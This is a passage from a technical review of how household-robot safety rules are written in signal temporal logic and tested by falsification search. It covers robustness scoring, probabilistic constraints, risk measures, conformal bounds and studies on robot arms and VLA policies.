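This also shows why bringing the signals to a similar size may not help. Multiplying vehicle speed by ten makes it comparable in size to engine speed. Across five versions of the rule with different speed limits, this scaling cut Breach's average from 11.2 successes in 30 to 0.4. When Zhang and colleagues watched the searches, they saw Breach searching for inputs that would push the engine past 4,780 rpm. The engine-speed clause had the smallest margin, but no input could make the model break it. In a kitchen, a search could waste simulations in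 the same way on a joint-torque clause if the arm always works close to its torque limit but its motors can't exceed it.

Their own method scores each clause separately, so it never puts the two margins on one scale. It uses an algorithm for the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide a limited number of coins between slot machines with unknown payouts. Each clause is treated as a machine. In each round, the algorithm chooses a clause, and an optimiser proposes the next input using only that clause's earlier scores. The program then runs a simulation with that input and computes only that clause's robustness. The search ends when a score falls below zero.

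The reward, called the hill-climbing gain, is the drop from the clause's highest robustness so far to its latest, divided by the highest. If a search brings the knife's distance margin from 0.05 m down to 0.02 m, the gain is (0.05 − 0.02)/0.05, or 0.6. In millimetres it is (50 − 20)/50, also 0.6. The algorithm favours clauses with a high gain and adds a bonus for clauses it has rarely tried.

This works for clauses joined by "and" because a run that breaks any one of them breaks the whole specification. To break a gated clause such as "knife in gripper → tip slower than 0.25 m/s", the search has to reach a moment when the robot holds the knife and moves it too fast. The method therefore measures the speed margin only while the knife is in the gripper. Zhang and colleagues assume that each half of this condition is easy enough to achieve separately, because otherwise there would be no such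 moments to measure.

The bandit method also beat Breach on 60 rules that had not been rescaled, averaging more successes in all eleven groups of rules. But it still succeeded in only 4 to 7 of 30 searches on the hardest fuel-control rule, depending on the scale. The published version handles two subformulas, while a household specification may have dozens. All the experiments used car models and a magnetic levitation system, whose signals mostly change smoothly. A contact-force margin stays at 140 N until there is contact, so its gain would be zero and only the bonus would make the search return to it.

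An author without bandit software can get much of the benefit by running a separate search for each clause. The clauses then need no common scale, but each gets only a share of the simulations.

### Changing how clauses combine

Other methods keep a single score but replace the minimum, because the minimum reacts to only one clause at a time. In the knife run, the score based on margins divided by their limits stays at 0.111 if the peak force rises from 120 N to 124 N, although the run is closer to violating the force limit. For each replacement, a specification author should check whether the score's sign still matches the verdict and whether large margins on other clauses can hide a severe violation.

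The table uses two runs, with each margin divided by its limit. In the first, the knife run, the margins are 0.167, 0.111 and 0.143. In the second, the blade comes within 6 cm of a person while the angle and force stay low, so the margins are −0.8, 0.9 and 0.9.

| Way of combining | Knife run | Blade at 6 cm | Sign matches the verdict? | Can a deep violation be averaged away? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
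| Minimum | 0.111 | −0.80 | Yes | No |
| Minimum with double weight on distance | 0.083 | −1.60 | Yes | No |
| Plain average | 0.140 | 0.33 | No | Yes |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean | 0.140 | −0.27 | Yes | It shrinks but stays negative |
| Additive | 0.045 | −0.80 | Yes | Not by other clauses, but a brief one counts for little |
| Smoothed minimum | 0.028 | −0.80 | Not always | No |

Weighted STL lets an author mark some clauses as more important. Multiplying a margin by a positive weight rescales it without changing the verdict. But doubling the distance margin from 0.167 to 0.333 makes the search less likely to work on distance, which is the opposite of what the author wanted. The weights in the table therefore divide positive margins and multiply negative ones, so an important clause has a smaller positive margin when it holds and a more negative one when it fails.

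A plain average is unsafe as a monitor because two large positive margins can offset the negative margin from a blade 6 cm from somebody's neck. The arithmetic-geometric mean (AGM) prevents this. If every margin is positive, it adds 1 to each, takes the geometric mean and subtracts 1. If any margin is negative, it adds up only the negative ones and divides by the total number of margins. Satisfied clauses therefore can't cancel a violation, but they do bring the score closer to zero. "Always" applies the same rules over time, so a run of 400 readings whose only negative reading is −0.8 scores −0.002.

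The additive score comes from the Valued Booleans framework, which stores the truth value separately from the size of the margin, so the verdict is correct by construction. *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* (Lidén Eddeland, Smallbone and colleagues, 2019) applies the framework to falsification. The table writes a false result as a negative number. If two clauses with margins x and y both hold, "and" gives 1/(1/x + 1/y), the formula for electrical resistors in parallel. If one fails, the score is the size of that violation, and if both fail, the sizes are added. For the knife run, the reciprocals sum to 6 + 9 + 7 = 22, so the score is 1/22. Every clause affects the score, and the one with the smallest margin affects it most.

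For "always", the additive score accounts for duration. When a clause is violated, its score is the violation summed over time, so a depth of 0.8 for a twentieth of a second counts the same as a depth of 0.04 for one second. This works better for a cup that tips and spills than for a blade. When the clause holds, long safe stretches can hide a near miss. If the knife stays 0.30 m outside the limit for ten seconds, sampled once a second, the score is 0.030. If it is 2 m outside for nine seconds and 0.04 m outside for one, the score is 0.034, which looks safer.

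When a clause holds, stating it twice also halves its additive score. This is awkward when a program writes one clause per fragile object, because a counter with forty glasses would score lower than one with four even if the robot came no closer to any of them. Adding doesn't solve the unit problem either. With the raw margins of 0.05 m, 5° and 20 N, the additive score is 0.049, and nearly all of it comes from distance. Zhang and colleagues doubt that any fixed way of combining margins avoids the scale problem.

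The smoothed minimum replaces the minimum with a formula based on exponentials, which gives an optimiser a smooth slope to follow. At the table's sharpness setting of 10, three clauses that each hold by 0.05 get a combined score of −0.06, which is a false alarm. For "or" and "eventually", the error is in the other direction, so a violated formula can get a positive score.

### What the comparisons found

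Dhonthi, Schillinger and colleagues (2021) compared six of these measures in *Study of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Metrics for Robotic Tasks Optimization*. They simulated a seven-joint Panda arm that had to visit three regions, one between 3 and 4 seconds, one between 8 and 10, and one between 13 and 15. An optimiser adjusted nine numbers that set the positions and durations of the movements. The table gives the share of trials in which the arm met all three requirements.

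| Measure | Bayesian optimisation | CMA-ES, an evolutionary method |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 12.7% | 1.7% |
| Smoothed minimum | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| Smooth robustness | 29.9% | 3.5% |
| Averaged | 9.9% | 0% |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean | 20.0% | 3.7% |
| Weighted average | 27.4% | 6.7% |

Smooth robustness combines ideas from the smoothed minimum and the AGM, and its sign is reliable. The weighted average approaches the ordinary minimum as its main setting increases. The averaged measure also gives the arm a higher score for meeting a requirement early. Dhonthi and colleagues list its sign as correct, but it can't handle nested operators, so it couldn't score the settling rule for a released cup.

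The differences are less firm than they look. Each experiment had about 60 trials, so with CMA-ES the best measure succeeded about four times and the ordinary minimum once. The optimisers were also looking for motions that satisfied the formula, whereas falsification looks for violations. Every predicate was a position, so the study didn't test mixed units or contact. The AGM takes signals scaled to between −1 and 1, and an arm's positions proved hard to scale that way because its workspace has no simple boundary. The study's table lists the ordinary minimum as "scale-invariant", but this means only that multiplying every margin by the same factor multiplies the score by that factor. It doesn't help when only the distances change unit.

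Lidén Eddeland and colleagues tested falsification on four models, including an automatic gearbox and a fuel controller. They compared the minimum, the additive score and a constant score that gives 100 for every pass and −100 for every failure. The constant score gives the search no information about the size of the margin, so it serves as a baseline for random testing. The table gives the number of successful searches, apparently out of 20.

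| Rule | Minimum | Additive | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine speed limit in fourth gear, with the throttle in a narrow range | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| After a gear change, stay in that gear for a set time | 12 | 4 | 13 |
| Three states of a signal converter stay within bounds, widest input range | 20 | 12 | 4 |
| A small artificial model, hardest setting | 3 | 3 | 20 |

No score did best in every case. The additive score did best on a gated rule with several conditions, where information about progress on each condition helps the search. It was designed for such rules and includes a factor that steers the search toward making the "if" part true first. In the artificial model, the margin grows as the inputs approach the faulty region, so both margin-based scores lead the search away from it.

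The same problem could easily arise in a kitchen. If a robot slows down near people until its camera loses sight of them, coming closer looks safer in every safe run. Lidén Eddeland and colleagues recommend including the constant score in every comparison. It takes no effort to implement, and if it finds as many failures as the chosen score, the margins aren't helping.

### People and crockery

Dividing by limits lets us compare a cut with a broken teapot, but the resulting ranking can be wrong. In one invented run, the blade passes 0.28 m from a person, which gives −0.067, and nothing breaks. In another, the blade stays well clear of everyone, but the gripper squeezes a teapot with 60 N against a limit of 20 N, which gives −2. Under the minimum, the second run scores thirty times worse.

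An author could give the clauses about people a weight of 100, which would make the first run score −6.7 and rank as worse. But if the gripper in the other run squeezed the teapot with 300 N, that run would score −14 and the order would flip again. Any fixed weight determines how large a violation involving crockery counts the same as a given violation involving a person, and somebody would have to defend that choice.

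Lexicographic ordering avoids the exchange rate. It ranks two runs by harm to people first and uses damage to crockery only to break ties. Measured distances are almost never exactly equal, so if a run with 1.51 m of clearance beat one with 1.50 m, the crockery would almost never affect the ranking. All runs that satisfy every clause about people should therefore count as tied on harm to people.

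The top group should contain violations at the level where harm to a person begins, and breaches of the buffer can go in a group below it. Otherwise, a blade 2 cm inside a 30 cm buffer would rank as worse than a shattered teapot, even though the blade hasn't hurt anyone. An author should also sort clauses by who could get hurt, not by which object the clause mentions. For example, a clause about a wine glass shattering on the floor beside a barefoot child belongs in the same group as the clauses about knives.

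If all safe runs counted as tied, a search couldn't tell which ones were closer to a violation, so the ordering is better suited to ranking violations already found. The search can handle the clauses about people separately, with their full margins and most of the simulation time. Fan and colleagues didn't face this choice because their scenes contain no people. A benchmark that adds people should publish separate severity figures for people and property, because readers can't recover either from a combined figure.

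## How is a safety rule stated when the home is unpredictable?

If a robot carries the same knife across the same kitchen ten times, the runs will differ. People and pets move, a wet handle may slip, and a carton may be fuller than it looked. The camera's estimate of a person's position may be wrong, or the detector may misclassify a tumbler as glass. Many VLA policies also use random numbers to generate motions, so the same image and instruction can produce different movements. The rule "always more than 0.30 m from every person" may hold in some runs and fail in others, so the specification has to state how often it may fail.

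"Probability" here can mean how often something happens over many runs, such as a grasp that slips once in ten attempts. An engineer can check this frequency by counting runs. "Probability" can also mean the robot's belief during a single run, such as a 95% probability, given the latest images, that nobody is within 0.30 m of the blade. The reliability of that belief depends on the model used to compute it.

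### Safe at each step or safe for the whole run

A guarantee that each step is safe with probability 0.9999 is much weaker than a guarantee that the whole run is safe with that probability. At 20 steps per second, a run of 10,000 steps takes a little over eight minutes. If the steps are independent, the probability that all of them are safe is 0.9999^10,000, or about 0.37. About 63% of runs would then contain a violation, whereas the whole-run guarantee allows a violation in only one run in 10,000.

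Steps a twentieth of a second apart are rarely independent. A misaligned camera, for example, gives wrong estimates at every step. If all the steps in a run are either safe or unsafe together, requiring each step to be safe with probability 0.9999 allows violations in only 0.01% of runs. But if every 10,000-step run has exactly one unsafe step, at a random moment, each step meets the same requirement and every run contains a violation.

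An author can limit the chance of a violation over a whole run by limiting it at each step, because the chance of at least one violation is never more than the sum of the chances at each step. This holds even if the steps are not independent. To keep that sum to 0.0001 over 10,000 steps with the same limit at each step, the chance of a violation at each step can be at most one in 100 million.

### Probability inside the predicate

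*Safe Control under Uncertainty* (Sadigh and Kapoor, 2015) puts the probability inside each predicate. In its probabilistic signal temporal logic (PrSTL), a predicate tests a random quantity and holds if the test passes with probability above 1 − ε. The knife rule becomes G (P(blade more than 0.30 m from the person) > 0.95). Because G ("always") applies to each step separately, the rule requires this probability at each step rather than over the whole task.

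If the robot's estimate of the distance has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the predicate simplifies to requiring that the estimated distance minus a multiple of its standard deviation exceed 0.30 m. The table gives the required distance for a standard deviation of 5 cm and the result for a robot that stays exactly at that distance.

| Allowed chance of violation per step | Estimated distance required | Chance of a violation in 10,000 independent steps |
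|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.38 m | Almost certain |
| 0.01% | 0.49 m | 63% |
| One in 100 million | 0.58 m | 0.01% |

The strictest guarantee requires only 20 cm more distance than the loosest, but it relies on the far tail of the Gaussian, where real errors rarely follow the formula. Sadigh and Kapoor argue that the Gaussian form isn't too restrictive and that it suits distributions with a single peak. But a toddler last seen near a doorway may now be in the hall or under the table, and a Gaussian fitted to both possibilities peaks between them, where she is unlikely to be.

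The robot's belief can also be wrong. In one example, a simulated quadrotor has to stay below a ceiling with a probability of 0.95 at each step, using its sensors to locate the ceiling. Its first estimate puts the ceiling too high, but it avoids a crash by updating the estimate as it flies. A monitor that checks only the robot's beliefs would have marked the early steps as safe, so a simulator should also check the true distance to the ceiling.

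In Sadigh and Kapoor's logic, negating a statement reverses the condition but keeps the probability threshold. The negation of "the person is within 1 m, with probability above 0.95" is "the person is more than 1 m away, with probability above 0.95". If the robot gives a 60% probability to the person being within 1 m, both statements are false. This helps with conditional rules such as "person within 1 m → tip slower than 0.25 m/s". With ordinary negation, the speed limit wouldn't apply at 60%, so the robot could move fast. With Sadigh and Kapoor's negation, the limit applies until the robot is more than 95% sure that the person is more than 1 m away.

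A specification can avoid probability thresholds by treating uncertainty as a signal. Tumova and colleagues describe a robot that must stay in one area until its position estimate is good enough and move slowly whenever the estimate is poor. A household version could be G (uncertainty about the person's position above 10 cm → tip slower than 0.10 m/s). Any STL monitor can check this rule if the robot logs its uncertainty.

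### Probability around the formula

Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications*, list several other logics that place chance constraints, meaning limits on the probability of failure, on single predicates. A specification can instead put the probability around a whole clause or formula, as in P(G (blade more than 0.30 m from every person)) ≥ 0.999. This limits the probability of failure over the whole run, and each clause can have a different limit. If the clauses about people jointly hold with probability 0.999 and those about crockery with probability 0.95, all of them hold together with probability at least 0.949.

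Yoo and Belta (2015), in *Control with Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic*, take this approach in a different logic that is also called PrSTL. They calculate the probability of "always" by multiplying the probabilities of the steps, and the probability of "and" by multiplying those of the clauses. In their example, a condition holds at five successive steps with probabilities 0.8, 0.7, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6. The formula requires it to hold at least once in the first four steps and at least once in the last four. These two requirements have probabilities of 0.988 and 0.976, which multiply to 0.964.

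The two windows share three steps, so the requirements aren't independent even if the steps are. With independent steps, the exact probability is 0.969. Multiplying the requirements' probabilities causes only a small error here, but if a clause with probability 0.9 is written twice, multiplying gives 0.81 even though the requirement hasn't changed. For a household specification, it is safer to run the simulator many times and count the runs in which the whole formula holds.

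### The person as a player

A probability for "the person steps back" is hard to justify, because people react to what the robot does. Muvvala and colleagues model the robot and the person as players in a stochastic game, in which both choose actions and chance affects the outcomes. In their block-stacking example, a grasp fails 10% of the time. The robot looks for a strategy with the highest probability of satisfying an LTLf formula.

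In an invented example, a robot can carry a knife directly past a person at the counter or take a longer route. The direct route has a 20% risk of breaking the distance rule if the person steps back, and none if they stay put. The longer route has a 3% risk either way, because it needs an extra grasp. If the model assumes that people step back 5% of the time, the direct route has a 1% risk and seems safer. But if this person actually steps back half the time, the risk is 10%. If the model instead treats the situation as a game where the person can choose either action, the direct route counts as a 20% risk, so the robot takes the longer one. The specification can then require a 97% chance of compliance, whether or not the person steps back.

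Muvvala and colleagues criticise worst-case planning as overly conservative, yet their solver still assumes that the person picks the action that is worst for the robot. They soften this assumption by limiting how often the person acts. In one version, the person gets one action for each robot action and could undo everything, so the robot can't guarantee that it will finish. In another, the person has a 5% chance at every state of ceasing to intervene. An earlier method allowed a fixed number of interventions, such as 30, after which the robot planned as though the person would never interfere again.

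The method assumes that the robot can see the whole state and knows the probabilities in advance. The game it solves also grows quickly. With five objects and nine locations, the game has 2.3 million states and takes over 11 minutes to solve. With ten locations, the program that builds the model ran out of memory. The states record only which object is where, so they can represent "close the jar before lifting it" but not a clearance of 0.30 m.

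### The worst runs behind a good average

A count of violations doesn't measure how severe they were. Suppose ten runs with the knife have these robustness values for the distance clause, in metres: 0.30, 0.28, 0.25, 0.22, 0.20, 0.18, 0.15, 0.10, 0.02 and −0.20. The average is 0.15 m, well above zero, but in the last run the blade came within 10 cm of somebody. The average of the worst two runs is −0.09 m.

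*STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes* (Lindemann, Matni and Pappas, 2021) proposed applying risk measures from finance to such scores. A risk measure turns a distribution of outcomes into one number. The value-at-risk at level 0.8 corresponds to the margin that at least 80% of runs reach, which is 0.10 m here. The conditional value-at-risk at the same level corresponds to the average margin over the worst 20% of runs, which is the −0.09 m. Both papers assign higher values to lower margins, so their published figures have the opposite sign.

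If the blade had touched the person in the worst run, that run's score would have been −0.30 m. The average would have fallen only to 0.14 m and the value-at-risk wouldn't have changed, but the conditional value-at-risk would have fallen to −0.14 m. Conditional value-at-risk is therefore the best of the three for clauses about people, where the severity of the worst runs matters.

Which controller appears safer can also depend on the measure. In the 2022 paper, Lindemann and colleagues tested four neural networks that steer a simulated car, running each 1,000 times under the rule that the car stay within 2.25 m of the planned path. The network with the best average margin broke the rule in 13.7% of runs, while another with a lower average margin broke it in 2.5%. All the first network's violations came in the first ten seconds, while it was correcting its starting position. A similar check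 in a kitchen would be to score the first seconds after each grasp separately.

Changing the level can also separate routes that were tied. The same paper compares six fixed routes for a delivery robot past two obstacles whose positions are uncertain. At level 0.9, three routes tie with a margin of 0.25. At level 0.975, the margins of two of them drop to between 0.08 and 0.09, while the third stays at 0.25.

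### What clean runs can certify

If a robot's true violation rate were 1%, it would have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of completing 300 independent runs without a violation. An engineer who observes 300 such runs can therefore state with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. With one violation in 300 runs, the limit rises to about 1.6%. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a violation, or nearly six months of continuous operation at eight minutes per run.

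A 1% rate is high for a knife rule, since a robot that carries a knife ten times a day could break the rule about 36 times a year. The confidence level holds only if the engineer fixed the number of runs beforehand. Someone who keeps testing an unchanged policy until it produces 300 runs in a row without a violation has much weaker evidence of a low violation rate.

The runs must also be independent draws from the conditions that the claim covers. Fifty runs from each of six starting scenes test the policy's random choices but cover only six arrangements of the kitchen, so they support a claim about those six scenes, not about kitchens in general.

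Robustness scores make the same 300 runs more informative. If the lowest score was 0.04 m, then with 95% confidence at least 99% of future runs under the same conditions will score 0.04 m or more. The general value-at-risk bound that Lindemann and colleagues use needs more than 18,000 runs to give a finite value at the 99% level with the same confidence.

The conditional value-at-risk is even harder to bound, because it depends on how bad rare runs are. In the driving study, the bounds on the average of the worst 15% of runs were wider than the range of possible scores, even with 1,000 runs per network. Unless they have far more runs than this, authors should treat the measure as a description of the tested runs only.

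### Forecasting the rest of a run

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee while a run is still in progress. Suppose a program forecasts, halfway through a knife run, the distance clause's final robustness. An engineer compares its forecasts with the actual scores in 99 past runs, called calibration runs, and ranks the errors (forecast minus actual score) from smallest to largest. If the 95th smallest error is 0.07 m, the monitor subtracts 0.07 m from every new forecast. A forecast of 0.12 m then means that the final robustness will be at least 0.05 m with 95% probability. If the forecast is 0.04 m, the lower bound is −0.03 m, which is a reason for the robot to stop.

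The calculation works for any distribution and any forecasting program, though a poor program needs a larger correction. It requires only that the 99 past runs and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 runs is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it is among the 95 smallest with at least 95% probability.

This assumption can fail in a home. The engineer may have collected the 99 runs in a laboratory, or the residents may have rearranged the kitchen. The monitor can also make the assumption fail. If the robot slows down whenever the corrected forecast is negative, its new runs no longer resemble runs in which it never slowed down, so the calibration runs should include the monitor's interventions.

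The 95% is also an average over all runs. If nobody is nearby in 90% of runs and the bound always holds in those runs, the bound can fail in half the remaining runs and still reach 95%. A separate calibration for runs with people nearby fixes this, but needs enough such runs. If the monitor updates its forecast at every step, the 95% applies to each forecast separately. To cover the whole run, the engineer should sort the calibration runs by their largest error at any step.

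The exchangeability assumption can be relaxed if conditions change only slightly. If the probability of any event differs by at most 3 percentage points between the laboratory and the home, a bound that holds with 98% probability in the laboratory holds with at least 95% probability in the home. In the example, the engineer would use the 98th smallest error instead of the 95th. Someone still has to justify the 3-point limit, which is difficult without data from the home.

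### Nobody knows the distribution of a home

All these probabilities depend on a distribution of situations, and nobody has that distribution for a particular family's kitchen. The distribution also changes, for example when a baby learns to crawl. A simulator that places people at random along a counter has a known distribution, but one that its designer made up.

Distributionally robust methods require the rule to hold for every distribution close to the tested one. Suppose 300 test runs without a violation have bounded the violation rate at 1%, but 5% of runs in the home involve situations the tests never included, such as a toddler under the table. In the worst case, the robot breaks the rule in all of those runs, and the bound rises to about 6%. This bound accounts for the gap between the tests and the home, but most of it comes from the unfamiliar 5%.

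Lindemann and colleagues prefer measuring robustness to counting violations, partly because failures often come from such shifts, and a run that satisfies the rule by a wide margin still passes if its trace changes slightly. But a small change in where a person stands can also make the robot choose a different route, which changes the trace greatly.

Worst-case methods assume that disturbances stay within a known range, with no distribution over it, and require the formula to hold for everything in that range. Tumova and colleagues point out that the range is hard to choose. If it is too wide, no plan may satisfy the formula, and if it is too narrow, the result could be catastrophic. For an underwater vehicle, they instead compute the largest disturbances under which it can still satisfy its formula, so that an operator can compare them with the actual currents. They also use ranges for collisions,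 where an object's exact speed after impact is hard to model. In a test, a robot pushing a floating object still had to replan as it went.

The same reversal works for the knife. Suppose the robot is standing still with the blade 0.60 m from a person's hand, and the person reaches towards the blade for 0.4 seconds. The robot takes 0.2 seconds to react, then backs away at 0.25 m/s. It can keep the 0.30 m clearance only if the hand moves slower than about 0.9 m/s, and an ordinary reach can be faster than that. If the hand moves at 2 m/s, the blade has to start at least 1.05 m from it.

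A safety rule can include the assumption that a person's hand moves slower than 2 m/s, as in G (H[0,1] (hand slower than 2 m/s) → blade more than 0.30 m away), where H[0,1] means "throughout the previous second". The robot then doesn't violate the rule if somebody lunges at it, and the distance requirement applies again one second after the lunge ends. The monitor should still log the close approach, because the person may have been hurt.

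For clauses about people, a speed limit like this is easier to defend than a probability, because a household can judge whether anyone moves that fast. A tested violation rate is good enough for most crockery, since a cup is easy to replace.

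## Do these formulas guide a search towards real failures?

Random testing takes about 30,000 runs without a violation to show that the violation rate is below one in 10,000. A search guided by a robustness score should find a rare violation much sooner, but only if the score falls as runs get closer to breaking the rule. For rules about contact, the score often stays flat until impact.

### A glass that the gripper misses

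In a hypothetical task, a robot reaches across a counter for a bowl, and the search can place a wine glass anywhere along an 80 cm stretch. One rule limits the force on the glass to 20 N. A stricter rule, "never touch the glass", uses a contact flag that is 0 or 1 and must stay below 0.5.

| What the gripper does | Robustness, force rule | Robustness, flag rule | Repaired force score |
|---|---|---|---|
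| Misses the glass by 40 cm | 20 N | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Misses it by 1 cm | 20 N | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Touches it with 5 N | 15 N | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| Knocks it with 35 N | −15 N | −0.5 | −0.75 |

Both rules give the two misses the same score, so neither steers the search towards the near miss before the arm first touches the glass. If the arm hits the glass only when the glass is in a particular 4 cm band, random placement puts it there about once in 20 tries. If the bowl also has to be in one particular position out of 20, the chance drops to one in 400.

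Car models show the same effect. In *Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals*, Ernst and Fejlek (2024) give a rule about a car's speed and its gear, which can only be 1, 2, 3 or 4. Robustness is constant over large regions of the inputs, so the optimiser CMA-ES almost always stops at once. A contact flag has even fewer values, only two. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a learned search that needed significantly fewer runs than the baselines on five rules and more on one. The likely reason, according to the paper, is that all the variables in that one rule were discrete.

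Gated clauses also have a flat region. An example is "knife in gripper → tip slower than 0.25 m/s", with the grasp coded as 0 or 1 and tested at 0.5. While the gripper is empty, the clause scores 0.5 whether the arm moves at 0.1 m/s or 1.5 m/s. The speed margin affects the score only once the robot has picked up the knife, so the score gives the search no sign that a scene in which the arm moves dangerously fast but just misses the handle is close to a failure.

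### Repairing the score

**Adding distance.** The score in the last column of the table is the force margin divided by 20 N, plus the closest distance between gripper and glass divided by 10 cm. The two misses now have different scores, and the score falls steadily as the gripper approaches, touches and then presses. It is still negative only when the rule is broken, because the distance is zero whenever there is any force.

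This works only if force and distance refer to the same pair of bodies. If a formula uses the peak force over all fragile objects but the distance to the glass alone, a 35 N knock on a teapot with the glass 40 cm away scores −0.75 + 4 = 3.25, and the search discards a real violation. The program should add the two margins for each pair and then take the minimum over all pairs. Using the smaller margin instead of the sum would cause a false alarm, since a permitted 5 N touch has a distance of zero, or less than zero if the simulated bodies overlap slightly.

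A gripper 4 cm from the glass and closing at 0.4 m/s would hit it in 0.1 seconds, while one 1 cm away and closing at 0.02 m/s would take 0.5 seconds. The first is probably the more dangerous near miss, though it ranks second by distance alone. To account for closing speed, the formula can use the shortest time to contact, capped at one second, instead of distance. The sign stays correct, but the search now favours brisk movements, including well-controlled ones that always stop in time, and may overlook an arm that leans slowly on the glass. The cap also creates a new flat region, because all runs that stay at least a second from contact get the same score.

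For "never touch the glass", the score can be a signed distance instead of a contact flag. This is the gap between the robot's surface and the glass, and it turns negative when they overlap. Its sign can disagree with the physics engine's contact flag if the distance program uses simpler shapes than the engine does. For example, if the program treats a mug and its handle as one solid block, a finger that passes through the handle without touching it scores about −1 cm. The distance can also mislead the search even when its sign is correct. A glass behind a closed cupboard door may be 2 cm from the gripper and impossible to reach, but the search will keep returning to it.

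For an event with no measurable quantity, such as "sanitised", the best available proxy is a measure of progress towards it, such as the gripper's distance from the sink.

The search can be split by phase. For the knife clause, a first search could look for scenes in which the robot picks up the knife, scored by the distance from gripper to handle. A second search would start from those scenes and minimise the speed margin over the steps when the robot holds the knife, as the bandit method of Zhang and colleagues does. The score stops matching the rule if the rule's consequence falls outside the phase. For example, "Released objects settle within two seconds" would always pass if the phase ended at the release.

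Restarting a search from a simulator state saved at the grasp could save time, but it requires the tester to restore the whole state. Dreossi, Dang and colleagues assume this is possible in *Efficient Guiding Strategies for Testing of Temporal Properties of Hybrid Systems*. Ernst and Fejlek note that a black-box model usually can't start from an arbitrary state, and that replaying each run up to the branching point leaves a saving of only about half. With a VLA policy, the tester would also have to restore any remembered images and any motions the policy has already planned. Otherwise, the restarted search could find violations that no complete run would produce.

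Splitting also helps with clauses joined by "and". Ernst and Fejlek ran CMA-ES from 50 random starting points on a rule about engine speed, and 12 of the runs found a violation within 2,500 simulations. After they added a clause about vehicle speed, no run found one, although inputs that broke the original rule would also break the combined one. *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (2024) describes a tool, Synthify, that tries to violate one clause at a time, usually the most promising and occasionally another. To save simulation time, it first builds a simple linear controller that mimics the AI controller. Building one would be difficult for a policy that works from camera images.

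With any of these repairs, the search should use the new score only to choose the next run, and use the original formula to decide whether a run violates it. For unfinished runs, Dreossi and colleagues guide the search with a rough estimate that assumes every signal will keep its last value, but they report a violation only when no possible continuation could satisfy the formula.

### Searching without robustness

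If no repair gives a useful slope, the search can aim for varied runs instead. Ernst and Fejlek's method keeps a library of past runs. It picks random target outputs, takes the past run whose outputs are closest to them, changes that run's input slightly and simulates again. Unusual runs are closest to more of the targets, so the search returns to them more often. In a kitchen, the outputs could include the gripper's path and the objects' positions, which differ between misses even when the force doesn't.

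Dreossi and colleagues combine variety with robustness, because a search that follows only low robustness scores can get stuck. Deshmukh and colleagues' algorithm has a setting for how many local steps to take before restarting at random. They recommend a small number when the score has sharp valleys. A small number is also better for contact rules.

In *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2024) search over whole environments. They note that most optimisers require a fixed number of continuous inputs, but a search over kitchens may need to swap a glass for a jug or add a third plate. Their method changes one part of an environment at a time and simulates only the part of the run that the change affects. It needs no robustness score, and in tests on a simulated obstacle-avoiding car it found failures with less effort than the alternatives.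 The reduction in effort would probably be smaller for a VLA policy whose camera captures the whole counter from the first step, because any visible change could alter the run from the beginning.

A third approach keeps the margins but considers each way of breaking a rule separately. In *Falsification and Control of CPS using the Language Set*, Abou-Mrad, Khandait and colleagues treat a trace of n readings as a point in n-dimensional space. For a force limit checked at three readings, the violating traces form three boxes, one for each reading that could exceed the limit. They run a separate search for each box and report speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. Their algorithms cover only rules about a single signal, and they wouldn't remove the flat region, because a trace with no contact is 20 N away from all three boxes no matter how widely the gripper missed.

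### Falsifying robot arms in Isaac Sim

The most direct evidence on manipulation comes from *Towards Building AI-CPS with NVIDIA Isaac Sim* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2023), which presents a benchmark and a falsification tool for a simulated Franka arm. The eight tasks are reaching a point, stacking cubes, putting a peg in a hole, balancing a ball on a tray, catching a thrown ball, pushing a ball into a hole, opening a door and laying a cloth on a table.

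Only two of the five reinforcement-learning algorithms used to train controllers, TRPO and PPO, produced controllers that worked. According to the benchmark's results page, *RQ2*, these controllers succeeded in more than 90% of 100 random trials on every task, except for PPO on the peg (85%) and the door (89%). Adding random noise to the robot's actions lowered success by less than 5% on most tasks, but by more on tasks that require precision.

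The falsification tool varies the starting position of the object or the target and uses RTAMT to compute each run's STL robustness. Zhou and colleagues compared random sampling, Nelder–Mead and dual annealing, which combines large random jumps with local search. They ran 30 falsification trials on each controller, with at most 300 simulations per trial.

Dual annealing did best overall. It had one success fewer than random sampling on ball pushing and on the peg task, both with the TRPO controller, but did noticeably better elsewhere. Nelder–Mead did poorly, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the many local optima of STL robustness. Flat regions would also hurt it, because it shrinks its search area when no neighbour scores better. Even well-trained controllers could be falsified.

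Random sampling is hard to beat when failures are common. If a controller fails from 15% of starting positions, random sampling needs about seven simulations on average to find a failure. With 300 random simulations per trial, 95% of trials find a failure when the failure rate is 1%, and 26% do when it is 0.1%. Guidance can therefore substantially increase the number of trials that find a failure only for controllers that rarely fail. For other controllers, it can only reduce the number of simulations needed.

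The monitor in this study checks whether the robot completed its task, so a counterexample may be a cube that falls off the stack or a peg that misses its hole. The study shows that STL can guide a search for task failures on a robot arm, but not that it can find safety violations such as broken glasses or blades near people. The controllers also receive exact object positions instead of camera images, which makes them much simpler than VLA policies.

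### Searches on VLA policies

Few studies seem to search for failures of a VLA policy by minimising the robustness of a safety formula. Most 2026 studies of these policies run them in scenes chosen beforehand and score the results. The table separates the two kinds of study.

| Study | System tested | Searches for failures? | How it judges a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Reinforcement-learning controllers for an arm | Yes | STL, for task completion |
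| *ROBOGATE* | Robot-arm policies | Yes | Metrics and a confidence score |
| Elimelech and colleagues | Neural controller for a car | Yes | Any formal specification |
| Fan and colleagues | VLA and other learned policies | No | STL |
| Mensah and Kress-Gazit | VLA policies | No | STL |
| Huang and colleagues | VLA and other learned policies | No | LTLf |
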